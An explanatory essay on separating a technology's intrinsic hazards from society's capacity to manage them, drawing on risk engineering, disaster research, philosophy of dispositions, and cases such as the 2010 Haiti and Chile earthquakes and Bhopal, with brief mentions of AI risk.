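# Distinguishing a Technology's Intrinsic Hazards from Society's Capacity to Manage Them

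## Hazard, exposure, vulnerability, capacity and risk

A technology's intrinsic hazards are the ways it can do harm because of what it is. Society's capacity to manage them consists of the resources, skills and institutions people use to prevent harm, absorb it and recover from it. People who call a technology dangerous may be referring to either, and often do not say which. Chlorine gas is poisonous however it is stored, but whether a leak kills anyone depends on how close the nearest houses are, whether the people in them hear a warning, and how well the local hospital can treat damaged lungs.

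Where the danger lies is partly a practical question, because people who see it in a technology itself will want to change the technology or do without it, while people who see it in the setting will want to prepare. This dispute is now part of much of the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), but engineers had it earlier over nuclear reactors, and disaster researchers had it over earthquakes and floods. Most of the terms come from those two fields.

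### Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk

On the engineering side, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, separated two words that public arguments over energy and transport tended to run together. A hazard, in their usage, is simply a source of danger. Risk also takes in the likelihood that the source will deliver actual loss or injury. Their example is the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it. In a rowboat the risk is great; aboard the liner *Queen Elizabeth* it is small. They write the relation as

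risk = hazard / safeguards

and draw from it the moral that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes, though never zero. Simple awareness counts as a safeguard too. A driver who knows about the hole in the road around the corner runs less risk than one who does not.

For the quantitative version they ask what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer fills one line of a table: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the damage *x*. The risk is the whole table, a set of triplets:

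R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

In a footnote they define hazard as the same table without the column of probabilities, H = {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}. So a list of everything that might go wrong at a plant, with the damage each accident would do, describes a hazard. Adding the likelihood of each accident makes it a statement of risk.

The formal definition fits the ocean imperfectly, because the damage in each line depends on who is there and what protects them. The same wave can drown a rower and do little harm to a passenger on a large ship. Changing the ship therefore changes the list of scenarios and damages, even though the ocean stays the same. The list describes the ocean alone only if we first fix a standard setting, such as a crossing with no safeguards. Risk assessors do something similar when they estimate inherent risk, before counting safeguards, and residual risk, after counting them.

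Kaplan and Garrick also object to the common saying that risk is probability times consequence, and prefer "probability and consequence". A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death have the same product, but few people would call them the same risk. They arrange the scenarios by severity and plot, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. The resulting curve is the risk, and summarizing it by its average loses a great deal of information.

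One objection to such tables is that nobody can list every scenario. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large 1975 American assessment of nuclear power plants, said they worried most about the accidents its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answer by adding a line for "other" scenarios, with its own probability. The main evidence for that probability is that nothing in the category has happened yet, since otherwise it would have its own line. This is decent evidence for a type of machine with thousands of years of combined operation, but very weak evidence for a new one.

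### The rattlesnake in the mailbox

Some people in Los Angeles once put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked, the man would have said it wasn't risky to reach in for his letters, but anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was. Kaplan and Garrick conclude from this case that risk is relative to the observer. They reject the phrase "perceived risk" because it suggests that an absolute risk also exists, and they think attempts to identify that absolute risk always end in somebody else's perception.

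A natural reply is that the man was in danger all along, whatever he believed, and their framework can accommodate this. They distinguish frequency, the share of trials in which something happens, from probability, which measures a state of knowledge. If a thousand men reached into a thousand such mailboxes, some definite number would get bitten, regardless of anyone's opinion. In the fuller version of their definition, the analyst does not claim to know the frequency *φ* of each scenario and puts a probability curve over its possible values, so the triplets become (sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), xᵢ). The curve, not the frequency, varies from one observer to the next.

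They add that risk varies only with the evidence, so two rational observers with identical information must assess it identically, a principle they take from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. But many others who treat probability as degree of belief, including followers of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, allow two reasonable people to start from different assumptions and so read the same evidence differently. The effect of those assumptions fades as data accumulate. When there is little data about a new technology, two careful people can agree on every known fact and still disagree about its risk.

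### The United Nations terms

Disaster researchers needed more than two words, because "safeguards" covers too many things. A village can escape a flood by standing on a hill, by having strong walls, or by leaving in time, and different agencies look after each. The standard definitions are in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016), which experts nominated by governments drew up over three sessions in Geneva. The Assembly adopted it on 2 February 2017. Disaster risk, in the wording that UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017) reproduces from it, is potential loss over a given period, "determined probabilistically as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity". (UNDRR is the UN's Office for Disaster Risk Reduction.)

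| Term | Meaning | For a storm on a low coast |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A source of potential harm, described without saying how likely the harm is | Wind and a surge of a certain height |
| Exposure | The people and things that a hazard could reach | Everyone living below the surge line |
| Vulnerability | How easily what is exposed comes to harm once the hazard reaches it | Light roofs, residents who cannot climb stairs |
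| Capacity | The resources, skills and institutions with which a society prevents, absorbs and recovers from harm | Building inspectors, hospitals, savings, neighbours |
| Preparedness | The part of capacity built in advance for a particular hazard | An evacuation plan, stocked shelters |
| Resilience | The ability of a society to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm, whatever its source | Shops and schools open again within weeks |
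| Risk | The possible harms together with their probabilities, given the hazard and the setting | A yearly 1 in 100 chance of 500 deaths |

The UN's experts use "preparedness" and "hazard" more broadly. They extend preparedness to emergencies of all types. More importantly, they characterise a hazard partly by its frequency and probability, which Kaplan and Garrick exclude. This causes little trouble with storms, because a century of weather records gives their frequency as well as their wind speed. It is a problem for new hazards, whose frequency may be unknown. Chemists may know that a compound is toxic long before anyone can say how often it will poison people, and laws that restrict substances on their hazard alone depend on being able to identify toxicity without knowing that frequency.

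People most often confuse exposure with vulnerability. The Global Disaster Preparedness Center's *Key concepts risk determinants* (2023) illustrates the difference with houses on a floodplain. A well-built house and a poorly built one on the same street are equally exposed, because exposure depends on location, but they differ in vulnerability, which depends on their condition. Cardona, van Aalst and colleagues (2012), in *Determinants of Risk*, a chapter of a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, add that people can be exposed without being vulnerable if they live on a floodplain but have enough money to adapt their building. They also say that nobody can be vulnerable to an event without being exposed to it. A page later, however, they write that a new hazard reveals weaknesses a community already had. The second statement seems better, because a flimsy house far from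 any fault line would still fall down in an earthquake.

### What the formula means

Trainers often compress all this into a single line:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability / capacity

No one has a unit of capacity such that twice as much of it halves the risk, so the formula is not a physical equation, though it looks like one. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) apply it to AI in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, where they call it "notional" and explain that the multiplication sign merely indicates interaction. They illustrate the three factors in the numerator with a chemical plant. Its owners can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, reduce exposure by building far from any town, or reduce vulnerability by giving the workers protective clothing.

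Although the formula is loose, its factors are multiplied, so risk is zero whenever any factor in the numerator is zero. A violent storm over an empty sea therefore carries no risk, whereas adding the factors would give it a sizeable one. Cardona and colleagues likewise observe that there would be no problem of disaster risk if people and property had stayed out of dangerous places. A crowded, poorly built town where the ground never moves has no earthquake risk either. This is consistent with Kaplan and Garrick's remark that risk is never zero, because they were discussing adding safeguards against a danger one still faces, and a passenger who stays ashore does not face the danger in their example.

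If the formula is taken literally, risk grows without limit as capacity approaches zero. But a storm cannot kill more people than live in its path, however weak the rescue services. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the formula this way when they argue that if people lost control of a powerful AI system, the ability to cope might be zero, and that because existential catastrophes are permanent by definition, the risk of them is "limitlessly great". Yet the loss of everything is still a finite number of lives, unless one counts the future as infinite. Their underlying point, that nobody recovers from a permanent loss, is sound and doesn't depend on dividing by zero.

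Suppose a severe storm has a 1 in 100 chance of striking a stretch of coast in any year, 10,000 people live within its reach, and it would kill 5% of them. A strike would then kill 500 people, and the expected toll is 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.05 = 5 deaths a year. If the authorities evacuate half the residents in time and stronger shelters cut the death rate among the rest to 1%, a strike would kill 50 people, and the expected toll falls to 0.01 × 5,000 × 0.01 = 0.5 deaths a year. These measures reduce the risk by 90% without changing the storm's likelihood or strength.

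| | Yearly chance of the storm | People in its path | Share killed | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 5% | 5 |
| Evacuation only | 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 5% | 2.5 |
| Shelters only | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 1 |
| Both | 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 1% | 0.5 |

The middle rows show how the factors interact. Evacuation saves 2.5 lives a year on a coast without shelters but only 0.5 on a coast with them, so the number of lives it saves depends on the other factors. For the same reason, one cannot divide the original five deaths between the storm and weak roofs, since removing either would prevent all five. The figures are also averages, of the sort that Kaplan and Garrick distrusted. The same average could describe a coast where about five people drown every year, but here it comes from 500 deaths in one year out of a hundred and none in the other ninety-nine.

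### Where capacity belongs

The table has no column for capacity, although capacity accounts for the whole reduction in risk. The evacuation plan lowered exposure, and the shelters lowered vulnerability. Dividing the result by a separate capacity score would count the same improvements twice. This is one reason many versions of the formula omit capacity. *Impact and risk*, from the Global Facility for Disaster Reduction and Recovery (GFDRR), multiplies only hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015), from UNDRR's predecessor, UNISDR, does the same. It appeared two years before the Assembly adopted the four-factor definition.

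Cardona and colleagues trace how researchers have related vulnerability to capacity. Early studies of climate change treated vulnerability as what remained after accounting for capacity. Other researchers treated the two as opposites, so that more of one meant less of the other. Critics pointed to communities that are highly vulnerable yet quite capable in some respects. A poor fishing town, for example, may have bad housing but a strong network of neighbours with boats. There was also a moral objection that describing people only by their weaknesses portrays them as helpless victims, when many are experienced at managing their own risks.

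Capacity also comes in several kinds, and a place may have one without another. A place that recovers quickly from floods may be bad at anticipating them, as Cardona and colleagues note, because anticipation and recovery require different institutions. A count of deaths on the day of the storm does not measure recovery. If the harm includes years of lost schooling and work, the ability to rebuild matters in its own right, and there is a case for keeping capacity as the fourth term.

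### The argument that disasters are not natural

If every factor is necessary, nature alone cannot cause a disaster, an idea that is older than the formula. After an earthquake and tsunami destroyed much of Lisbon in 1755, Voltaire wrote a poem that cited the ruins against the philosophers who taught that all is well. Rousseau, in *Lettres sur divers sujets de philosophie, de morale et politique*, replied to him on 18 August 1756. He wrote that nature had not gathered twenty thousand houses of six or seven storeys there, and that if the inhabitants had lived more spread out and in lighter buildings, the damage would have been much smaller and perhaps nil. He blamed some of the deaths on people going back for their clothes, papers or money. He added that earthquakes also happen in deserts, but no one talks about them because they do no harm to the gentlemen of the cities.

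Rousseau was defending providence, but a modern reader can find exposure, vulnerability and even evacuation in a single paragraph of his. Disaster researchers took up the argument two centuries later. In 1976, Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner published an article arguing that disasters are not natural. It became the usual reference for the claim, though others had made it before. The claim is now close to official doctrine. *Stop writing about Natural Disasters*, a page on PreventionWeb, a UN-run website for disaster specialists, states that hazards are natural and disasters are not.

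Many researchers who study social vulnerability still call the resulting disasters natural. *A Dilemma of Language* (Chmutina and von Meding, 2019) examined 589 articles from six disaster journals that dealt with human vulnerability and contained the words "natural disaster". Of these, 522 used the phrase apparently without regard to its implications, 59 used it to distinguish disasters with a natural trigger from accidents and wars, and only 13 criticised it. Because the sample includes only articles that contain the phrase, it cannot be used to estimate how common the phrase is in the field.

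Chmutina and von Meding think the phrase does harm because it lets the people responsible for bad planning and poor regulation blame freak events. In 1999 the geographer Harold Brookfield objected to neglecting geophysical change and laying all the blame on human forces. They reply that nobody does this. Yet they write that the deaths and damage result from human acts and omissions "rather than from acts of nature", and PreventionWeb uses nearly the same words. The formula implies that neither a hazard nor vulnerability is ever sufficient on its own, so it does not support "rather than". Kelman and Golding, in *Unnatural hazards*, set out the standard argument that the difference must come from vulnerability, since the same hazard sometimes ends in disaster and sometimes does not. But the same reasoning can also be used to show that the difference comes from the hazard. Port-au-Prince, the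 capital of Haiti, was full of fragile buildings for decades before an earthquake caused a disaster there.

Most of these writers put more weight on society than on the hazard mainly because society is easier to change. Cardona and colleagues observe that policy can often change vulnerability and exposure within a few years, while the hazard stays as it is. That is a good reason to work on the human factors, but it depends on what people can change. The argument holds for earthquakes because nobody can prevent them. It needs adjusting for technologies, because people make them and can sometimes make them differently or decline to make them.

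### Haiti and Chile in 2010

The usual illustration compares two earthquakes that struck six weeks apart. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti on 12 January 2010, and a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck Chile on 27 February. Each whole step on the magnitude scale represents about 32 times as much energy, so the Chilean earthquake released some 500 times as much as the Haitian one (Lovett, *Why Chile fared better than Haiti*). Yet about 400 times as many people died in Haiti, with 222,570 deaths compared with 562 in Chile, according to figures from the international disaster database EM-DAT cited in FIU Extreme Events Institute's *The 2010 Haitian earthquake aftermath*.

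The obvious explanation is preparation. Scott Ashford, an engineer at Oregon State University, told Lovett that Chile's building codes are comparable to California's and that the country inspects its buildings. Lovett adds that Haiti's codes were non-existent or badly enforced. Paul Caruso of the US Geological Survey, interviewed in *Chile's quake larger but less destructive than Haiti's* (Wayman, 2012), thought that Chile's stricter codes had probably saved thousands of lives.

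But the two countries differed in the hazard they faced as well as in their readiness. The Haitian earthquake began 13 kilometres underground and 25 kilometres from the capital. The Chilean one began offshore, at least 25 kilometres deep and 325 kilometres from Santiago, and shaking weakens with both depth and distance. Very large earthquakes also put much of their extra energy into slow vibrations, which are less effective at knocking down walls. Magnitude measures what happens at the fault, while the Mercalli scale measures shaking where people feel it. On the Mercalli scale, Haiti had more people and more towns in the zones of severe shaking, according to GOOD's *Transparency*, a graphic comparing the two events. *Why Haiti Suffered More Than Chile* (Stark, 2010) ranks population density, distance and depth above all other factors, including the money that countries can spend on protection.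 Early reports attributed about half of Chile's deaths to the tsunami, which building codes do little to protect against.

The Haitian death toll is disputed. The Los Angeles Times' *Haiti* (2011) gave a range from under 46,000 to over 300,000. A study based on surveys of the capital's neighbourhoods, summarised in the Canada-Haiti Information Project's *Key facts and figures on Haiti's 2010 earthquake*, estimated between 46,000 and 86,000. In Wald (2013), *Review of "Uncovering the 2010 Haiti earthquake death toll"*, the seismologist David Wald, reviewing another estimate, warned that the right answer may not be knowable. Even 46,000 deaths, however, would be some 80 times the Chilean figure. Economic damage was greater in Chile, because a richer country has more property to damage. EM-DAT puts it at $32.7 billion in Chile and $8.7 billion in Haiti, in 2015 dollars.

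The pair of earthquakes therefore shows that an earthquake's size at its source is a poor guide to the deaths it causes. It does not show how much of the difference in deaths is due to Chile's building codes and inspectors, because that would require comparing different buildings under similar shaking.

Cardona and colleagues review a much larger literature on extreme weather and climate and find that the causes of losses depend on the scale of the event. In frequent, moderate events, people's vulnerability explains much of the loss. In rare, extreme events, the intensity of the event and the number of people in its path explain more than vulnerability does. They have high confidence in both findings. The slogan that disasters are not natural therefore applies better to floods and storms that recur every few years than to events that exceed anything a town could have built for.

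## What it means to call a danger intrinsic

"Intrinsic" is harder to define for a technology than for an earthquake. Someone who calls a technology intrinsically dangerous may mean that the danger comes from its internal make-up, as cyanide's danger comes from its chemistry. They may mean that the danger persists in every society that could realistically have the technology. Or they may mean that nobody can remove the danger without defeating the technology's purpose. Even in familiar cases, one of these claims can be true while another is false.

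| Danger | Does it rest on the thing's make-up? | Does it persist across realistic settings? | Is it inseparable from the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead poisoning from leaded petrol | Yes | Yes, wherever cars burned it | No, engines run on other fuel |
| Electrocution by mains current | Yes | No, it is rare where builders follow wiring codes | Yes, a current that can heat a kettle can stop a heart |
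| Burglary with a stolen master key | No, the same piece of metal is harmless if the locks are different | No, the owner can change the locks | Yes, a key that opened nothing would be useless |

Even good institutions could do little to reduce the harm from leaded petrol while people kept burning it, but refiners removed the lead and drivers kept their cars. Electricity cannot be made harmless and still be useful, although few people die from it in countries with decent wiring.

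### Dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if someone struck it, even if nobody ever does. Hazards are similar. Chlorine in a sealed cylinder is poisonous even though it is poisoning no one, so it makes sense to speak of a hazard before there has been any harm. Philosophers call the feature of an object responsible for a disposition its causal basis. The causal basis of the glass's fragility is something about its microscopic structure that, together with a blow, is enough to break it.

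The standard view is that dispositions are intrinsic. According to the philosopher David Lewis, two things that are exactly alike in themselves and subject to the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. The condition about laws is needed because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions explains, an identical glass under different laws might bend when struck and then spring back.

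Sydney Shoemaker's front-door key is an awkward case for this view. The key has the power to open his front door, but if a locksmith changes the lock, it loses that power although nothing about the key has changed. George Molnar answered that the key only ever had the power to open locks of a certain type, which it still has. On his account, being able to open Shoemaker's front door is not a further property of the key.

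Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that Molnar's answer fails, and that the key is one of many such cases. Weight is another, since a rock weighs less on the Moon. Her most relevant example is vulnerability. A city that bombers could destroy stops being vulnerable to air attack if its government builds an air defence system outside the city limits that shoots down every hostile plane, even though the city's streets and buildings haven't changed. So two cities could be perfect duplicates and differ in vulnerability. The encyclopedia follows McKitrick and treats the standard view as refuted.

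Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, replies that the city stays vulnerable behind its defences, just as glass stays fragile when nobody hits it. His reason is that the city would be vulnerable if someone destroyed the air defence. But McKitrick can agree with that, since destroying the defence would make the city vulnerable again. Park likewise argues that the key can still open the door because it would do so if someone put the old lock back. By that test, any key can open any door, since someone could fit a matching lock.

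Park is right that something about the city has not changed, since its buildings would still collapse if a bomb hit them. In disaster researchers' terms, the air defence has reduced the city's exposure but not its vulnerability. McKitrick uses "vulnerability" in its everyday sense, which covers both. Distinguishing the two removes much of the disagreement over this example, but leaves McKitrick's general point that a thing's liability to suffer or cause harm can change while the thing itself does not.

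### Whether "dangerous" works like "fragile" or like "vulnerable"

Park's thought experiment about fragility also helps explain danger. If a universe contained only a piece of glass, most people would still call the glass fragile. If it contained only a vial of cyanide, it would still seem right to call the cyanide toxic, but odd to call it dangerous, because there would be nobody for it to endanger. A thing has to be dangerous to someone, and in that respect "dangerous" is closer to "vulnerable".

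Even toxicity depends on the body exposed to it. Cyanide kills by blocking an enzyme that human cells need to use oxygen. If our cells worked differently, the same cyanide would be harmless to us, much as Shoemaker's key stops working when the lock is replaced. Lewis, following C. B. Martin, noted in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that dispositions can come in pairs, where two things are disposed to respond to each other and jointly produce the response. Poison and body are such a pair, and so are hazard and vulnerability generally. Park observes that we tend to attribute the disposition to whichever member of the pair makes the event conspicuous. We call glass fragile because it visibly breaks, and we call cyanide deadly because of what it visibly does to a person.

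Toxicity depends on both the chemical and the human body, but we can treat it as a property of the chemical alone because human cells vary little from country to country and no government can reform them. Institutions differ much more, and governments do reform them. A danger that depends only on human bodies will therefore look like fragility, while one that depends on inspectors, hospitals or habits will look like vulnerability.

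An escape of smallpox from a laboratory would be more dangerous to the world today than in 1975, though the virus's intrinsic danger hasn't changed. A sample frozen then is the same virus now and would affect an unprotected person in the same way. But health services stopped routine vaccination once they had eradicated the disease, so the population now has far less immunity.

A thing's internal properties still matter. Contessa, in *Do Extrinsic Dispositions Need Extrinsic Causal Bases?* (2012), argues that some dispositions can be extrinsic even if the causal bases of all dispositions are intrinsic. The key's power to open this particular door depends on the lock, but the key contributes only its shape and stiffness. Most technological dangers are like this. How dangerous the frozen virus is depends on who has immunity, but the virus contributes only its intrinsic properties. Someone who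 says the danger is "in the technology" can therefore be right that its causal basis is there, but wrong that the danger itself is intrinsic.

### The metal rod

People also confuse how safe a thing is with how much anyone knows about its safety. An online debate about AI safety standards used the example of a metal rod that an engineer wants to use in a car. With the same rod, the car is equally safe whether the rod meets a published safety standard or nobody has ever written one, because the rod's strength is in the metal. But without a standard, using the rod would be much less sensible, since the engineer would have no good grounds for trusting it.

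This fits Kaplan and Garrick's view that risk depends on what the observer knows. An untested rod may be strong, but a reasonable engineer has to allow for the chance that it is not. A certified rod may still snap if the test it passed was lax. Engineers also rate rods for a particular load, temperature range and length of time, so the same rod may be fit for one machine and unfit for another. The answer to "Is it safe?" therefore depends on whether the question is about the metal, the job the rod has to do, or the evidence.

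In the example, the rod is the same with or without a standard, but in practice standards change which rods are sold. A manufacturer who has to pass the test will throw out weak batches. Drivers in a country with standards will therefore probably have better rods, even though a standard doesn't strengthen any rod that already exists.

### The neutral-tool view

A rifle can kill because of how it is made, and people who defend rifles seldom dispute this. They dispute that the rifle is the thing to worry about, usually with the National Rifle Association's slogan that guns don't kill people, people kill people. In *On Guns and other Devices*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg treats the slogan as an example of what most people believe, that technologies are neutral means to whatever ends we have. He contrasts this with the view that a society where guns circulate freely is a different place from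 one that controls them strictly.

Scientists and engineers often take for granted the view that technology is neutral. The examples in *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) include Noam Chomsky's remark that a hammer can build a house or crush a skull, and the mathematician Hannah Fry's remark that GPS began with nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. Heyndels states the thesis in a strong form: "Necessarily, technological artifacts do not embody moral values." Because this version claims necessity, a single possible counterexample would refute it.

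Its main philosophical defence is Pitt (2014), *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*. As Heyndels sets out the argument, if an object contained moral values, we should be able to observe them in it, and we can't, so it has none. The claim that we can't observe them is the weak point. Pitt defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, and a hammer can't endorse anything, so his definition more or less guarantees the conclusion. Heyndels thinks values are what people endorse, not the act of endorsing, and that observers can often tell from an object what its makers wanted. For example, a full account of a bench with spikes to stop homeless people sleeping on it has to mention what the spikes are for.

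The outcome of this argument hardly matters to the question of danger, since a landslide has no moral values and can still bury a village. If Pitt is right, we shouldn't blame guns, but guns may still add to the number of deaths. In a 2017 essay for the think tank IEET, John Danaher says that guns may not kill people by themselves but make it much more likely that people will die in a particular way. He adds that autonomous weapons can kill people by themselves, so the slogan would be literally false of them.

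The slogan is partly right. The same model of rifle does far more harm in some places than in others, so something besides the rifle must explain the difference. But this comparison can't show how much guns contribute, because that requires varying the guns while holding the people fixed. Concluding from it that only people matter is the same mistake as concluding from the earthquakes in Haiti and Chile that only buildings matter.

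### Winner's two claims

Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts have Politics?* (1980) is the best-known reply to the neutral view. Winner starts from a maxim that was popular among social scientists, that the social or economic system around a technology matters and the technology itself does not. He grants that the maxim has "an obvious wisdom", since it corrects the naive idea that technology develops under its own momentum and then moulds society to fit. But he objects that, taken literally, it implies that technical details never matter.

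He makes two claims against it, and the weaker is that designs embody choices. His famous example is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. He says Robert Moses, who ran much of New York's public building for decades, had them built too low for buses in order to keep out poor and black people, who were less likely to own cars. Heyndels notes that other scholars have disputed this history, but thinks the dispute doesn't affect the logic, because a merely possible bridge of this kind is enough to refute a thesis about what is necessarily so. The history still matters to anyone assessing real dangers, who needs to know what designers actually do.

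Winner also gives an example of a technology that favored some people much more than others, though nobody intended it to. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester so expensive that only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973.

The weaker claim attributes a danger to one design of a technology rather than to the technology itself, so a different design may avoid the harm. Taller bridges would have let the buses through, and a cheaper harvester might have suited a small farm.

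Winner's stronger claim is that some technologies require a particular social order, or at least go much more easily with one. His clearest case is the atomic bomb, which he argues needs a centralised, rigid chain of command for as long as it exists, because any looser arrangement would be too dangerous. He is more cautious about other cases, such as solar power. Its advocates often say that it suits a decentralised society, but it doesn't require one. He also asks whether the required order stays inside the technical system or spreads beyond it. A ship in a storm may need a captain whom everyone obeys, but that doesn't mean its home country needs an authoritarian government.

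The history of nuclear weapons supports the narrow version of the claim. Democracies and one-party states have both built the bomb, and all of them tightly control who can use it, but their governments remain very different. So the bomb seems to require strict control over its use while leaving the rest of a country's politics fairly open.

This stronger claim is that the danger persists, which people can check by looking at the range of societies that have had the technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow later made the same kind of claim about accidents in certain industrial systems. Showing that institutions matter refutes neither claim, because under both, the technology limits which institutions will work.

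### Whether cyberspace favours the attacker

Many officials and analysts believe that computer networks favour attack over defence. If so, the danger would persist whoever ran the networks. They reason that attackers and defenders search for flaws in the same software, but an attacker needs to find only one before the defenders fix it. Suppose a system has 500 flaws, and its defenders have a 99% chance of fixing any given flaw before an attacker finds it. If the flaws are independent, the chance that the defenders fix all 500 in time is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1%. With only 10 flaws, it would be about 90%. Larger, more complex systems have more flaws, so complexity appears to help the attacker.

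Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, accepts that this gives the attacker some advantage in principle, but argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) that the outcome depends heavily on how organisations manage the complexity. Software companies can check for common errors before they release a product. Defenders have complete access to their own systems, which attackers lack, and can scan and update them continually. In the example above, if better routines raised the defenders' chance on each flaw from 99% to 99.99%, their chance of winning every race would rise from under 1% to about 95%, even though the software would be just as complex.

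Slayton also objects to measuring the balance by cost alone. She defines it as the benefit minus the cost of attacking, compared with the benefit minus the cost of defending. These amounts depend on what the attacker wants. Stealing data is often cheap, but breaking a particular machine is harder because the attacker needs to understand both the machine and the computer that controls it.

Her main evidence is Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel used to damage centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Much of what the attackers had to know about the centrifuges was not on any computer, so they needed human spies, who are expensive and run serious risks. Slayton estimates that the operation probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and set the programme back by less than three months. She adds that both sides valued the programme at far more than they spent,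 so a determined government might well launch such an attack again.

In an ISSF roundtable on Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, one reviewer took her to argue that some kinds of offence have an advantage against some kinds of defence, and concluded that "there is no technological determinism." That seems a little strong. Slayton herself says that the complexity of cyberspace tends to raise the cost of defence, and this is a fact about the technology. Stuxnet was also an unusually demanding attack that required knowledge of centrifuges, which a ransomware attack on a hospital does not. Slayton has shown that attackers do not win everywhere, but they may still win in most of the places that matter if most organisations are badly run and likely to stay that way.

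The question was still open in 2025. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) found nine arguments in the literature for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one, and examined how AI might change them. Slayton found that skilled labour, not equipment, accounted for most of the cost of Stuxnet to both sides. If AI makes that labour cheap, 2017 estimates of the balance will be of little use in judging it today.

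### Trevor Kletz and the tank at Bhopal

Chemical engineers have thought hard about whether a process can be made less dangerous and still serve its purpose. In 1974 a leak at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, exploded and killed 28 people. The leak was large because the process was inefficient. Only 6% of the hydrocarbon became product on each pass, so the plant constantly recirculated a large quantity of hot, flammable liquid. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, drew a lesson that the official inquiry had missed, which was that plants should hold less hazardous material. *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (National Academies, 2012) identifies his 1977 lecture, "What you don't have, can't leak", as the origin of the approach now called inherently safer design.

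According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012), Kletz advised eliminating hazards where possible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them. Alarms can fail, and people can miss them. One way to reduce a hazard is to keep less of the dangerous material, and another is to substitute something safer. Kletz preferred keeping less, because a plant that holds less is smaller and therefore cheaper.

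The Bhopal disaster of 1984 became the standard example. Methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, escaped from a tank at a Union Carbide pesticide factory in the Indian city. According to NSPE, the American society of professional engineers, water had entered the tank while the plant was shut down and reacted with the contents, giving off heat. The release killed at least 3,000 people and permanently damaged the health of more than 100,000.

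Methyl isocyanate was an intermediate, which the factory made in one step and used up in another. Kletz (2009) writes in *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* that storing it was convenient but not essential. If the factory had used the chemical as fast as it made it, he says, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank. Many companies reached the same conclusion and cut their stocks of such intermediates within a year. Kletz also applied his slogan to people, who can't be hurt if they aren't there. He blamed the size of the death toll on the shanty town that had grown up beside the factory.

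The factory might have avoided methyl isocyanate altogether. In *Plant Design for Safety*, Kletz notes that chemists can make the same pesticide, carbaryl, from the same three raw materials by reacting them in a different order, so that methyl isocyanate never forms. However, one of those raw materials is phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War, so the plant would still contain a toxic gas. *Flixborough 50 Years On*, in The Chemical Engineer, mentions that some manufacturers now make phosgene on site as they need it, to avoid transporting and storing it in bulk.

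Whether the danger at Bhopal was inseparable from the plant's purpose therefore depends on how one describes that purpose. If it was to have a stock of methyl isocyanate ready for use, nothing could have removed the danger. If it was to make carbaryl, a different process would have worked. If it was to protect crops, other pesticides were available. The National Academies say that hazardous chemicals such as methyl isocyanate are often a necessary part of manufacturing. This is compatible with Kletz's view, because a manufacturing step can need a chemical without the factory having to store a tank of it. People who want to keep a technology tend to describe its purpose more narrowly than people who want to replace it.

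It is also hard to show that a danger is inseparable from a technology, because someone may find a way round it. After Flixborough, one company began research on a process that would hold less hydrocarbon, but gave up because the industry already had more capacity than it needed, not because the chemistry had failed. NSPE describes a newer process that uses a gas for the same reaction and holds much less material. Nitroglycerine was notorious for exploding when jolted, but Alfred Nobel reduced this danger without losing its power to blast rock. He soaked it into a porous earth and sold the result as dynamite, which miners could carry safely.

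Weapons are the extreme case of intrinsic danger. Engineers can make a bomb less likely to explode accidentally in storage, but they can't remove its ability to destroy things without defeating its purpose. So even with weapons, anyone who calls the danger intrinsic has to specify which harm they mean.

### Stating the range

A workable rule is that anyone who calls a danger intrinsic should name the harm and the range of settings in which they think it occurs. Methyl isocyanate will injure anyone who breathes enough of it, in any country and under any management. A large tank of it can kill thousands only where thousands live nearby. Both statements are true, and they don't conflict because they describe different harms in different ranges of settings. The claim that "cyberspace favours the attacker" is easier to assess if it is narrowed to thieves who want data from organisations that are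 slow to update their software.

If the range of societies is too narrow, we learn little about the technology from the claim, since almost anything is dangerous among people determined to kill each other. If the range includes every society one can imagine, the claim is nearly always false, because one can imagine a population of perfectly good people, or McKitrick's perfect air defence. The claim that advanced AI is dangerous whoever builds it covers a wide range, but it is limited to builders who might exist.

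Most of the disagreement will be over which settings count as realistic. Kletz concedes that it is difficult to control where people build in a country like India, but says the authorities must still keep them from living too close to hazardous sites. Someone who thinks Indian planners in 1984 could have kept the land around the factory clear will say the danger came from a failure of planning, while someone who thinks they could not will say a tank of that size was bound to threaten people in any growing Indian city of the time. They can agree about the chemical, the tank and the number of dead, but they need to settle how well Indian cities of that period could enforce a planning rule.

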